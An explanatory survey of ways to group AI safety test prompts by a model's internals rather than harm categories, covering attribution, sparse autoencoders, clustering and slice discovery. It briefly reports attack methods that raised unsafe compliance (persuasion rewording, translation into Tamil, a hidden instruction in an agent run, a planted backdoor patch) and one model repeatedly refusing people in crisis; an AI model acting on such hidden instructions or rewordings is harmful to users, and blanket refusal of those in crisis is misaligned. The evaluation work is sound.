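# Organising AI safety test sets by a model's internal computation instead of human harm categories

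## What does it mean to sort safety tests by what happens inside a model?

A safety test set for a language model is a collection of prompts that invite harmful answers and a method for judging whether the answers are harmful. Developers use these sets to compare models and find where a model needs more work. They usually report a separate failure rate for each type of harm, such as fraud, violence or privacy violations. The alternative is to group the prompts by what the model computes while processing them and measure the failure rate in each group.

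AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, is a large test set of the usual kind, with prompts sorted by human harm categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories. The model under test answers every prompt, a panel of other language models judges whether each answer breaks the rules for acceptable content, and the benchmark turns the judgements into an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. The twelve hazards are a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories that people wrote and that testers use to sort prompts and report results.

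A failure rate depends on the judge as well as on the model. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which has ten prompts in each of 44 categories, counts an answer as a failure whenever it gives substantial help with the unsafe request, even if it opens with an ethical warning. AILuminate accepts legal or medical advice if it comes with a disclaimer, so the same legal answer can pass AILuminate and fail SORRY-Bench. The judge in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges and found their verdicts much less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on violence. One of the six, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of the answers in a group of advice and decision-making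 prompts as unsafe, while the others did not. Such errors affect the results however the prompts are grouped.

### Forty prompts that ten categories hide

Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts in ten categories of 100. Forty of the prompts, four in each category, share some internal property. The model fails on 20 of those 40 and on 30 of the other 960.

| | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
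| Hidden group, within one category | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Everything else in that category | 96 | 3 | 3.125% |
| The category as reported | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Hidden group, across all ten categories | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Everything else | 960 | 30 | 3.125% |
| The whole test set | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

All ten categories have a 5% failure rate. A developer who sees these results will conclude that failures are rare and evenly spread, and will have no reason to look at one category before another. Going through a single category by hand would probably not help, since two failures among four prompts look like bad luck. The pattern becomes clear only when someone pools the four prompts from every category and finds 20 failures in 40, compared with about two in a random batch of 40. These prompts might share a failure mode, which is a way of behaving unsafely that recurs across many prompts.

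The numbers are invented, and they can only be calculated if somebody can tell which forty prompts belong together, which is a generous assumption. But averages do hide poor results on subgroups in practice, and medical imaging has a well-documented case. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the network scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, and 0.77 on those who did not. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the network did worst on the untreated patients, who were in the most danger. The overall score was closer to the score for patients with drains because they made up four in five of the cases.

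The same researchers then tried to recover the subgroup automatically by clustering the X-rays on the network's internal numbers. This worked for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. On a second dataset, of bones and joints, the method separated almost nothing (metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other). *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) builds on the more encouraging finding, that a network's internal representations often carry information about subclasses nobody labelled. These results come from image classifiers, though, and may not hold for unsafe answers from language models.

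### Activations, gradients and attributions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer adds to. Each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose individual units are called neurons. The numbers the model computes at a given layer and token are called its activations.

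A toy model might represent each prompt with three numbers. A question about picking a lock might give (2.0, 0.0, 1.0), a question about opening a jammed lock (1.8, 0.1, 1.1), and a request for a bread recipe (0.0, 3.0, 0.2). The two lock questions are close together, and the recipe is far from both. A real model has thousands of numbers for every token at every layer, so getting one vector per prompt means choosing a layer and then either choosing a token or averaging over all the tokens.

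Activations show what is present inside the model, but what is present may have little influence on the answer. A gradient measures how fast an output score changes when one internal number, such as an activation, changes slightly. Suppose the score measures the model's tendency to begin its answer with a refusal. If raising an activation from 2.0 to 2.1 raises that score by about 0.05, the gradient is about 0.05 divided by 0.1, or 0.5.

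Attribution combines the activation and the gradient to estimate how much an internal component contributed to a given output. The simplest version multiplies them, so an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.5 give an attribution of 1.0. A component with a gradient of zero gets an attribution of zero, even if its activation is 5.0. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) explains that attribution estimates the effect of setting a component to zero. An attribution of 1.0 means the score should drop by about 1.0. Setting each component to zero in turn would give the true effects, but a large model has far too many components for that. The gradient gives estimates for all of them at once.

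The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, and it can be badly wrong when the score doesn't. Suppose the score equals the square of the activation divided by eight. At an activation of 2.0, the score is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is again 1.0, but setting the activation to zero lowers the score by only 0.5. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of this kind of error to the layers downstream of the component and proposes a correction that also measures the curvature. The correction removes the error in this example, and a multi-step version cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the gradient from a copy of the model that has been made linear for the given input. The textbook *From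 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating large attribution scores as a shortlist and checking them by changing the activations themselves.

### Features, and how to test them

Single neurons are hard to use for grouping prompts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, if the dictionary holds three features with the directions (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the SAE can express the activations (3, 1) as twice the first plus once the second, leaving the third inactive. Training pushes the SAE to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping feature activity low. Another model usually writes a short label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it most.

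In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

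A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the same activations it takes as input. A transcoder's features therefore approximate a step of computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the standard design, which uses one transcoder per layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) contrasts this design with cross-layer transcoders, which use one MLP's input to predict contributions to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones.

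The stability of such features matters to anyone who builds groups from them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open transcoders and found that many of the most active features in late layers were near-copies of single neurons. These tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. The remaining features varied much more, so the shape of a cluster built on them might depend on the training run.

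Steering checks all of this directly by changing activations during a run to see whether the output changes. A factor of 0 switches an activation off, and a factor of 2 doubles it. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Attribution picked out 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged, even though the group had high attribution and a sensible name. For the forty hidden prompts, the corresponding experiment would be to switch off whatever they share and count the failures again.

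### From vectors to groups

The obvious alternative to these internal measurements is a text embedding, a vector that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning. "How do I pick a lock?" might become (0.9, 0.1) and "Ways to open a lock without a key" (0.8, 0.2), whichever model is being tested. Embeddings take little compute and work even when outsiders can't access a model's internals. Testers can also use them to look for themes outside their predefined harm categories, as *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) did. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features instead, because an outside embedding isn't tied to the model being tested and its dimensions are harder to interpret than sparse features. These are reasons to expect internal measurements to work better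 than embeddings, but they aren't evidence that internal measurements do.

Whatever vectors are used, an algorithm then groups items with similar vectors into clusters. K-means is the most common choice. The user picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. For example, four prompts might lie at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, with starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, the prompt at 1 is assigned to the first centre and the other three to the second, which moves to their average, 7. In the second round, the prompt at 2 is closer to the first centre and joins that cluster. The centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5, and the final clusters are {1, 2} and {9, 10}.

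K-means favours compact, round clusters. Spectral clustering treats the items as a network, with links based on how similar each pair is, and tries to divide the network where the links are weak. In practice, it computes new coordinates from the links and usually runs k-means on those. If prompt A resembles B, and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common, spectral clustering can still keep all three together because B connects them.

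The silhouette score measures how cleanly a grouping separates its items. For each item, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is b minus a, divided by the larger of the two. For the prompt at 1, a is 1 and b is 8.5, which gives 0.88. The average over all four prompts is 0.87, close to the maximum of 1. If the clusters had been {1, 9} and {2, 10}, the average would have been about −0.44. Researchers often try several values of k and keep the one with the highest score. The score doesn't take failures into account, so prompts can form well-separated clusters, by language for instance, that all fail at the same rate. A high score also doesn't show that a person could say what a cluster means.

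### Three claims that are easily confused

Arguments for sorting tests by internals tend to run together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The difference claim, that internal groups do not line up with human categories, is the easiest to support. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes ten safety-related features. One spans virtually every harm category, from drug purchases to hate speech, and another follows creative, narrative ways of framing a harmful request, though a third targets systemic fraud and institutional harm. But a difference may not be useful to a tester. The most diffuse of the ten features was only slightly more active on prompts that the model refused than on benign ones. In the 1,000-prompt example, the forty prompts would cut across the ten categories just as thoroughly if they failed at the same 5% rate as the other prompts.

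The prediction claim is that internal groups predict failures better than the alternatives. In the example, a tester who ran only the forty prompts would find 20 of the 50 failures with 4% of the effort. To establish the claim for a real model, researchers would have to fix the groups in advance, then compare them with harm categories and text embeddings on the same new prompts. Groups built from the failures themselves don't count as evidence of prediction. *FailureScope* (2026), for example, concludes from silhouette scores that which models fail on a task is a better guide to organising failures than the task's content, but its vectors draw heavily on records of passes and failures, so they sort failures that have already happened. Bohacek and colleagues also describe a hard-question confound, where a feature looks like a weak spot only because it is active on the hardest items. A safety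 tester would have to rule out that a model fails often on an internal group simply because the prompts in that group are more cunningly written.

The discovery claim, that internal groups reveal failures nobody had named, is the most ambitious. A group can predict very well without revealing anything new. If the forty prompts were all requests in slang, the finding would be useful but hardly new, because SORRY-Bench already includes slang among the 20 ways it rewrites its prompts. The chest drains were not a new discovery either, because a radiologist had spotted them while reviewing the network's mistakes before the clustering recovered them. Bohacek and colleagues' method recovered documented weaknesses such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and also found some that they believe nobody had studied, such as poor performance on appeals to intuition. However, a model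 can reason badly about intuition without doing anything unsafe.

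## How are human harm taxonomies made, and what do they miss?

Most harm taxonomies are made by collecting forbidden uses from AI companies' policies, the law and earlier test sets, then merging the entries that overlap.

### Where the categories come from

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) built CatQA, a set of 550 questions, to measure how much safety a model loses when developers train it further for a particular task. They took its 11 categories, such as illegal activity, malware and privacy violations, from a combined list of the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. They split each category into five subcategories and wrote ten questions for each subcategory with the help of a language model that had no safety training.

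Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench's taxonomy by merging those of ten earlier datasets and splitting up vague categories such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 then sorted the prompts from those datasets into the draft categories. Four of the researchers read the prompts that didn't fit and decided whether to add a category or split an existing one. They repeated the process until all four thought the list was complete. The 44 categories fall into four domains. The largest has 19 categories and covers help with crimes and civil wrongs under US law. Hate speech has its own domain because the US constitution often protects it, while in Germany it can be a crime. Of the other two domains, one covers topics on which companies' policies differ, such as advice on adult content, and the other covers professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give.

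An MLCommons working group that anyone could join chose AILuminate's twelve hazards by consensus. Ghosh and colleagues divide them into physical, nonphysical and contextual hazards. The two contextual hazards, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, and a tester can leave out either one if it doesn't matter for the product.

New lists are also based partly on old ones. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived 15 categories and 57 subcategories from safety standards (including AILuminate), the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and earlier benchmarks. They kept the categories that appeared repeatedly in these sources. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it probably excludes harms that appear in only one source.

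All of these are lists of topics. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, object that such flat lists often mix concepts from different levels, which makes labels overlap and leaves it unclear what went wrong. In HarmProfile's list, for example, most categories name a harm or a subject, but the last one covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and similar tricks, which are ways of getting a model to do harm.

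ATBench contains 1,000 recorded runs of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. It tests how well other models can spot and diagnose the 497 unsafe runs. It labels each unsafe run separately by source of risk (8 categories), failure mode (14) and real-world harm (10). In one example, an agent reads text containing a hidden instruction, skips a verification step and posts a summary to a chat server. The source is the hidden instruction, the failure is the skipped check, and the harm is the spread of unreliable information.

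This is the closest a human list comes to describing errors. However, the three axes allow 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, so the 497 unsafe runs can cover less than half of them. People also wrote the 14 failure modes in advance, so a failure they hadn't thought of has to go under the nearest existing label.

### One request, two lists

The table below paraphrases six CatQA questions. The second column shows where each question falls in CatQA, and the third shows where AILuminate's definitions suggest it would fall.

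| Request | CatQA | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Making nerve gas at home | Physical harm (weapon making) | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Making a bomb from household chemicals | Illegal activity (weapon) | Indiscriminate weapons, violent crimes or nonviolent crimes, depending on the bomb and its purpose |
| Taking out a loan in someone else's name | Fraud and deception (identity theft) | Nonviolent crimes |
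| Building a fake identity from stolen data | Economic harm (financial fraud) | Nonviolent crimes |
| Having a sexual conversation with a minor | Adult content (sexually explicit dialogue) | Child sexual exploitation |
| Faking a campaign advert with AI video | Political campaigning (election advertising) | No clear place; perhaps defamation, if the advert lies about a living person |

These differences affect what a tester sees. Suppose a model helps with every request about identity theft. In CatQA, the failures would be split between two categories. In AILuminate, they would all fall under nonviolent crimes, alongside arson, drug-making and hacking. The tester couldn't tell from either set of results that the problem was identity theft.

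The fifth row is more worrying because a company that allows adult content might reasonably ignore CatQA's adult content score, and would then also ignore a question about the sexual abuse of children.

Each AILuminate prompt has one hazard label, but the people who rate answers only decide whether an answer is unacceptable under any of the twelve hazards, and they don't have to say which. If a model reveals someone's home address in reply to a prompt about fraud, the failure counts under fraud. The privacy grade therefore measures how the model handles prompts labelled privacy, rather than how often it violates privacy across all prompts.

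### The case for human categories

A fixed list of harm categories lets people compare models. Xie and colleagues gave the same 440 requests to 56 models. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model helped with 12% of them, and the Llama 3 model of the same size helped with 35%. Google's Gemini Pro helped with 33%, and Gemini 1.5 with 7%. These results can be compared because every model was tested on the same prompts and categories. If testers built the groups from each model's internals, a group in one model might have no counterpart in another.

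However, the comparison only holds within one benchmark. On SORRY-Bench, version 0.2 of Mistral 7B failed about twice as often as Vicuna 7B (67% against 35%). On another safety benchmark, SALAD-Bench, the order was reversed, with 20% for Mistral and 56% for Vicuna. The benchmarks differ in judges and settings as well as categories, and Xie and colleagues warn against comparing scores across them.

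Human categories can also match the distinctions in a developer's rules. SORRY-Bench has separate categories for advice on adult content and for generating sexually explicit content. OpenAI's published rules allowed the first and forbade the second, and GPT-4o mostly helped with the first and refused every request in the second. The two scores can therefore be used to check whether the model follows those rules. Combining the two kinds of request, even if the model represents them similarly, would give a single score that corresponds to neither rule.

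Human harm categories also help with public accountability. AILuminate's intended users include standards bodies and policymakers, and its definitions are public, so people can dispute them. Under one definition, damaging falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years are acceptable. A historian or a bereaved family might disagree with that rule, and they don't need to know anything about neural networks to say so. The test itself is less open, because MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't tune their models to them.

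The best argument for taxonomies, though, is that they let people make sure a test set covers rare and grave harms. AILuminate gives indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation as many prompts as any other hazard because people decided that those subjects deserved the attention. Clustering only groups the prompts already in the pool. If the pool contains three prompts about nerve agents, an algorithm looking for large, well-separated groups will probably put them in a group about something else. If it contains none, no method of grouping will reveal the gap. Xie and colleagues were able to find categories with too few prompts, and write more, because they had a list to check against.

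### Where the lists fall short

The same check found that the earlier datasets covered topics unevenly. Across the ten that Xie and colleagues examined, prompts about fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were each nearly three times as common as prompts about self-harm. An overall failure rate from such a dataset therefore mostly reflects the most common topics. Giving every category the same number of prompts corrects the imbalance between listed categories, but it doesn't add requests that fall outside them. SORRY-Bench itself has no requests that combine several kinds of risk, and no innocent-sounding questions that might draw an unsafe answer.

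Some prompts are nearly duplicates. CatQA has a question under religious intolerance about inventing a news story that links a religious group to terrorism, and the same question without the word "religious" under terrorism and extremism. A model that answers one will very likely answer the other, and the results will then count one failure twice, in two subcategories.

Labels also overlap, especially when they describe errors. Li and colleagues asked three graduate students who knew the field to label 50 unsafe runs from ATBench. The students matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of risk, 84.7% on the harm, and only 67.3% on the failure mode. People agreed much more readily that something had gone wrong than on what it was. An earlier review of all 1,000 runs changed just 5 verdicts of safe or unsafe, but 165 of the finer labels. The best model tested named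 the right failure mode in only 16.5% of unsafe runs. Labelling is hard partly because each run gets only one label of each type, even when it has several causes.

The most basic weakness of a topic list is that a request's topic may have little to do with why the model fails. SORRY-Bench rewords requests while keeping the same 44 topics. GPT-4o helped with 30% of the original requests, but with about 95% of those rewritten using a persuasion technique called misrepresentation. Rewriting requests in technical vocabulary raised the rate by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight models tested this way. If a model fails because it gives in to persuasion, a report by topic will show failures almost everywhere but won't show the cause.

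A single harm category can contain several different failures. Ma and colleagues collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models and found that harassment took quite different forms across models. DeepSeek's model wrote step-by-step instructions, Grok used hostile symbols, and Kimi made up realistic personal details. A benchmark that only counts failures would record these as the same result.

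### Grouping prompts by their text

Grouping prompts by their text embeddings is a halfway option between using human categories and using a model's internals. The groups come from the prompts, so nobody has to write the categories first.

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to compare five open safety datasets, including AILuminate, in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*. They aimed for at least 1,635 prompts from each dataset. They turned each prompt into a vector with MiniLM, a small embedding model, and reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. They then used K-means to divide the prompts into six clusters, the number with the highest silhouette score. GPT-4 named each cluster based on a few of its prompts.

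The dataset from the company Gretel concentrated on privacy, while WildGuardMix concentrated on self-harm. This is useful to a developer who was planning to rely on only one dataset, but it is weaker evidence about the natural categories of harm. The best silhouette score was 0.470, but the researchers had chosen their settings to make that score high, and UMAP can distort distances. GPT-4 also named the clusters from an existing taxonomy and never used the "other" option, so the exercise produced no new category.

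The median prompt is over 700 characters long in the Gretel and WildGuardMix datasets, but between 55 and 136 in the other three. Gretel and WildGuardMix are also the two datasets that stood out for their subjects, so some of the separation may come from style. Bennion and colleagues treat prompt length as a possible confound.

Ghosh and colleagues tried something similar on AILuminate alone. K-means produced 13 clusters, and GPT-4 named two of them "violent crimes" and another two "intellectual property". The text clusters broadly followed the taxonomy, unsurprisingly, since MLCommons had asked its suppliers to write prompts for each hazard.

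#### How many different prompts are there?

A set of attack prompts, which are worded to make a model misbehave, may contain many versions of the same idea. A plain average then counts that idea many times. *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to deal with this redundancy.

Suppose a test set has ten prompts. Eight are variations on one request and succeed 10% of the time. The other two differ from those eight and from each other, and each succeeds 70% of the time. The plain average is 22%. If the eight count as one concept, there are three concepts, and the average is (10 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 50%. Both figures are correct, but the first is an average over the prompts in the set and the second is an average over the distinct ideas in it.

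The difficulty is knowing how many concepts there are, and the method estimates this from the data:

1. It starts with a loose guess that the number of concepts is about half the number of prompts, with a lot of room for error.
2. For each candidate number, it merges the prompts with the most similar embeddings until that many clusters remain.
3. It assumes that all the prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success.
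4. It gives more weight to the candidate numbers that fit the observed successes and failures well.
5. It averages the success rates over the clusters and combines the results for all the candidate numbers according to their weights.

In a simple example of the fourth step, two prompts are each tried 25 times. If one always succeeds and the other never does, the results favour separate clusters by nearly ten trillion to one. If each succeeds 12 times, the results favour a single cluster by about three to one.

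Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four attacks and two models, measuring how well it predicted results for unseen prompts. They used a logarithmic score, where values closer to zero are better. The version with clusters scored better in all eight comparisons. The widest gap was −96.8 against −567.3, for prompts that try to get a model to output raw terminal control codes, and the narrowest was −48.1 against −74.9. However, the baseline was weak, since it assumed that every prompt in an attack had the same chance of success. The experiment shows that text clusters predict failures better than no clusters, but it doesn't compare them with human categories or with groups built from a model's internals.

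#### Themes inside and across categories

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* looked for patterns that its six preset harm categories might miss. The researchers wrote 2,160 scenarios in which a simulated user develops a crisis, such as psychosis or suicidal thinking, while talking to a chatbot. Four models played the chatbot, and another model judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or left it unchanged. They then embedded the scenarios and ran k-means twice, first on the whole set and then within each cluster, which gave 12 clusters.

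Psychosis was the main harm in at least three of the clusters. The models' replies improved the situation 34.8% of the time in one, 45.3% in another and 55.5% in a third. Each cluster had more than a hundred scenarios, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A single score for psychosis would have hidden them. The researchers suspect that the easiest cluster contains more recognisable symptoms, but they did not test this.

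They also clustered the 51,693 harmful replies, each together with the user's message, and found 15 groups. Some followed the subject, such as the groups about eating disorders, where 94.3% of the replies came from the anorexia scenarios. Others cut across subjects. One group of 2,104 replies offered a lot of sympathy but no guidance, and drew on addiction, suicide and depression in similar proportions. Another had 810 replies, 98.4% of them from Llama 4 Maverick, that mostly repeated "I can't help with that" to people in crisis. A test that rewards refusals would have counted those replies as successes.

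These groups come closer to failure modes than any list of topics, because the vectors include what the model wrote. That also means the groups can only be formed after the model has failed. The labels were less distinct than the clusters, and the model that named the clusters gave three of the fifteen the label "minimizing emotional distress".

### What a text embedding cannot know

A prompt's embedding comes from a separate model, so it stays the same even when two models under test react to the prompt in opposite ways. When Xie and colleagues translated their requests into Tamil, the share that Google's Gemma 7B helped with rose from 18% to 74%. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 67% to 18%, apparently because Mistral struggled with the language. A tester who grouped the Tamil prompts together could still measure both rates. But the embedding doesn't show that Tamil makes Gemma less safe and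 Mistral less able to help, or that the prompts might need different groupings for each model.

Llewellyn and colleagues' method only partly solves this problem. The test results influence the number of clusters, but the text alone determines which prompts merge first. If two prompts have almost identical wording but the model treats them very differently, the method can separate them only by also splitting many other clusters.

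A prompt's embedding also can't distinguish between different causes of the same answer. One model may help with a fraud because it didn't recognise the request as fraud, while another may recognise it and help anyway. The first needs better detection and the second needs a stronger tendency to refuse, but the embedding is identical in both cases. Before the model answers, the difference could only show up in its activations.

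## Has clustering by internals ever found a failure nobody was looking for?

Yes, it has in image classifiers. The best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag, but researchers had already found that fault by hand. The same clustering then found another fault they had missed.

### The horse tag and the aeroplane border

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically. They scored almost the same on horses (81.6 and 80.5 out of 100), but the Fisher vector classifier relied on a copyright tag that appeared near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse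 photographs. Erasing the tag from a photograph of a horse stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made it classify the car as a horse.

This is called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A test score can't reveal the effect if the test images have the same tags as the training images.

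The researchers' clustering method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, has five steps:

1. It makes a heat map of each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the output. It works backwards from the output score, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 6 and 2. This is attribution applied to pixels.
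2. It shrinks each heat map to a 20 by 20 grid, which gives 400 numbers per image.
3. It links each heat map to the ones most similar to it.
4. It uses spectral clustering to estimate the number of groups and assign each heat map to one.
5. A person looks through the groups for anything odd.

The fourth step builds a matrix from the links. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of one image's links, and each off-diagonal entry is the negative of the link weight between two images. The number of eigenvalues at or near zero indicates the number of groups. Suppose four images form two pairs, each joined by a link of weight 1, with no links between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second value still indicates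 two groups.

The method found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two contained upright and wide photographs with the tag. Clustering the photographs directly did not separate the tagged ones. Clustering the neural network's heat maps did not separate them either, because that network did not use the tag. The groups depended on what each model used, which can't be determined from similarity between inputs.

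The genuine discovery came from the neural network. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges, which usually added strips of plain sky to pictures of aeroplanes. The clustering picked out a small group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised partly by these strips. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting heat maps by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by changing the padding. Random noise at the edges lowered the aeroplane score, and plain sky-blue edges raised it for pictures of other things. The network still recognised aeroplanes well, mostly from the aeroplanes themselves, so the padding was more a bad reason for its answers than a source of wrong ones.

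Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, planted faults to see which such methods could detect. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in one dataset, giving the network a possible shortcut. In another version, they added the patch to a tenth of all the images and relabelled those as aeroplanes, which created a backdoor. They looked for images with unusual activations among those labelled as aeroplanes. The search scored a perfect 1.0 for the backdoor but barely above 0.5, the level of guessing, for the shortcut.

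The researchers tested heat-map clustering on handwritten digits. For each digit, they coloured a fifth of its images and trained a separate network. The heat maps of coloured and white images separated clearly for six of the ten digits, and in five of those six the network had clearly learned to rely on the colour. For the digit 8, colour badly disrupted the network's predictions, but the heat maps did not separate. The two experiments used different images and different algorithms, so comparing them doesn't show whether attributions work better than activations.

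### Looking for groups with many errors

Heat-map clustering groups a model's decisions, both right and wrong. Slice discovery looks for groups of inputs, called slices, that have something in common and that the model handles badly.

GEORGE, the method introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind*, forms groups first and checks their accuracy afterwards. It clusters the activations from a classifier's last hidden layer separately within each class. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so classifiers often fail on the exceptions. In every trial, one cluster contained at least 91% of the water birds on land, but these birds made up as little as 19% of the cluster. A person looking through it might see mostly water birds on water and miss the pattern.

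GEORGE also found a group outside the dataset's labels. In 70% of trials on images of skin lesions, it separated out a cluster of benign lesions that had mostly needed a biopsy for diagnosis. At least 77% of the lesions in that cluster had needed one, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier scored 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. The researchers could identify this cluster because they knew which lesions had been biopsied.

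d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, made errors part of the search. Their method looks in the last hidden layer for a compact region where the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, is as high as possible. The region has to cover a minimum share of the data (2% for images and 5% for text), or it would shrink to a few terrible mistakes. Once the method has found a region, it discounts the errors there and searches again.

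One test of the method used 20,000 Amazon reviews and a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The first region the method found was full of Spanish reviews, which the model consistently classed as negative because it had learned the task only from English sentences. This is a real failure in a text model, and the method found it without language labels, though anyone who thought to test Spanish would have found it too.

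*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups images into slices by embedding, correct label and the tested model's prediction. Each slice therefore tends to contain one kind of mistake, such as false alarms. The embedding comes from an outside model, such as CLIP, that places images near text with a similar meaning. This lets Domino describe each slice with a phrase, but it also means that Domino uses the tested model's errors and not its activations.

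### How many planted failures do they find?

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests, each with a dataset, a classifier and at least one known slice of the data where the classifier did badly. They created these slices by making a subclass rare, correlating the correct label with an irrelevant feature, or mislabelling part of a subclass. The data included faces, everyday objects, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Their method, Domino, recovered 36% of the slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%.

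The researchers also compared embeddings while keeping the rest of Domino the same. They measured precision at ten, the share of a slice's ten top-ranked items that belong to the planted group. For classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, outside embeddings beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned a shortcut, probably because a classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them, while one that has barely learned a rare subclass may hold little information about it.

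This is the most direct evidence here on whether internals work better than embeddings, and it mostly favours embeddings. *No Subclass Left Behind* offers a counterargument. If two groups had identical activations in the last hidden layer, the classifier would have to treat them identically, so any gap in accuracy implies some separation. That separation may be too slight for a clustering algorithm to find. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the classifier was only 40% accurate on blond men, its worst group. Retraining it with clusters from its own activations raised the worst group's accuracy to 54%, and using clusters from an outside embedding raised it to 87%. But on the other three datasets, the classifier's own activations worked better.

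A retest produced similar results. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on four datasets with known weaknesses. The table shows precision at ten on ordinary neural networks.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
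| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

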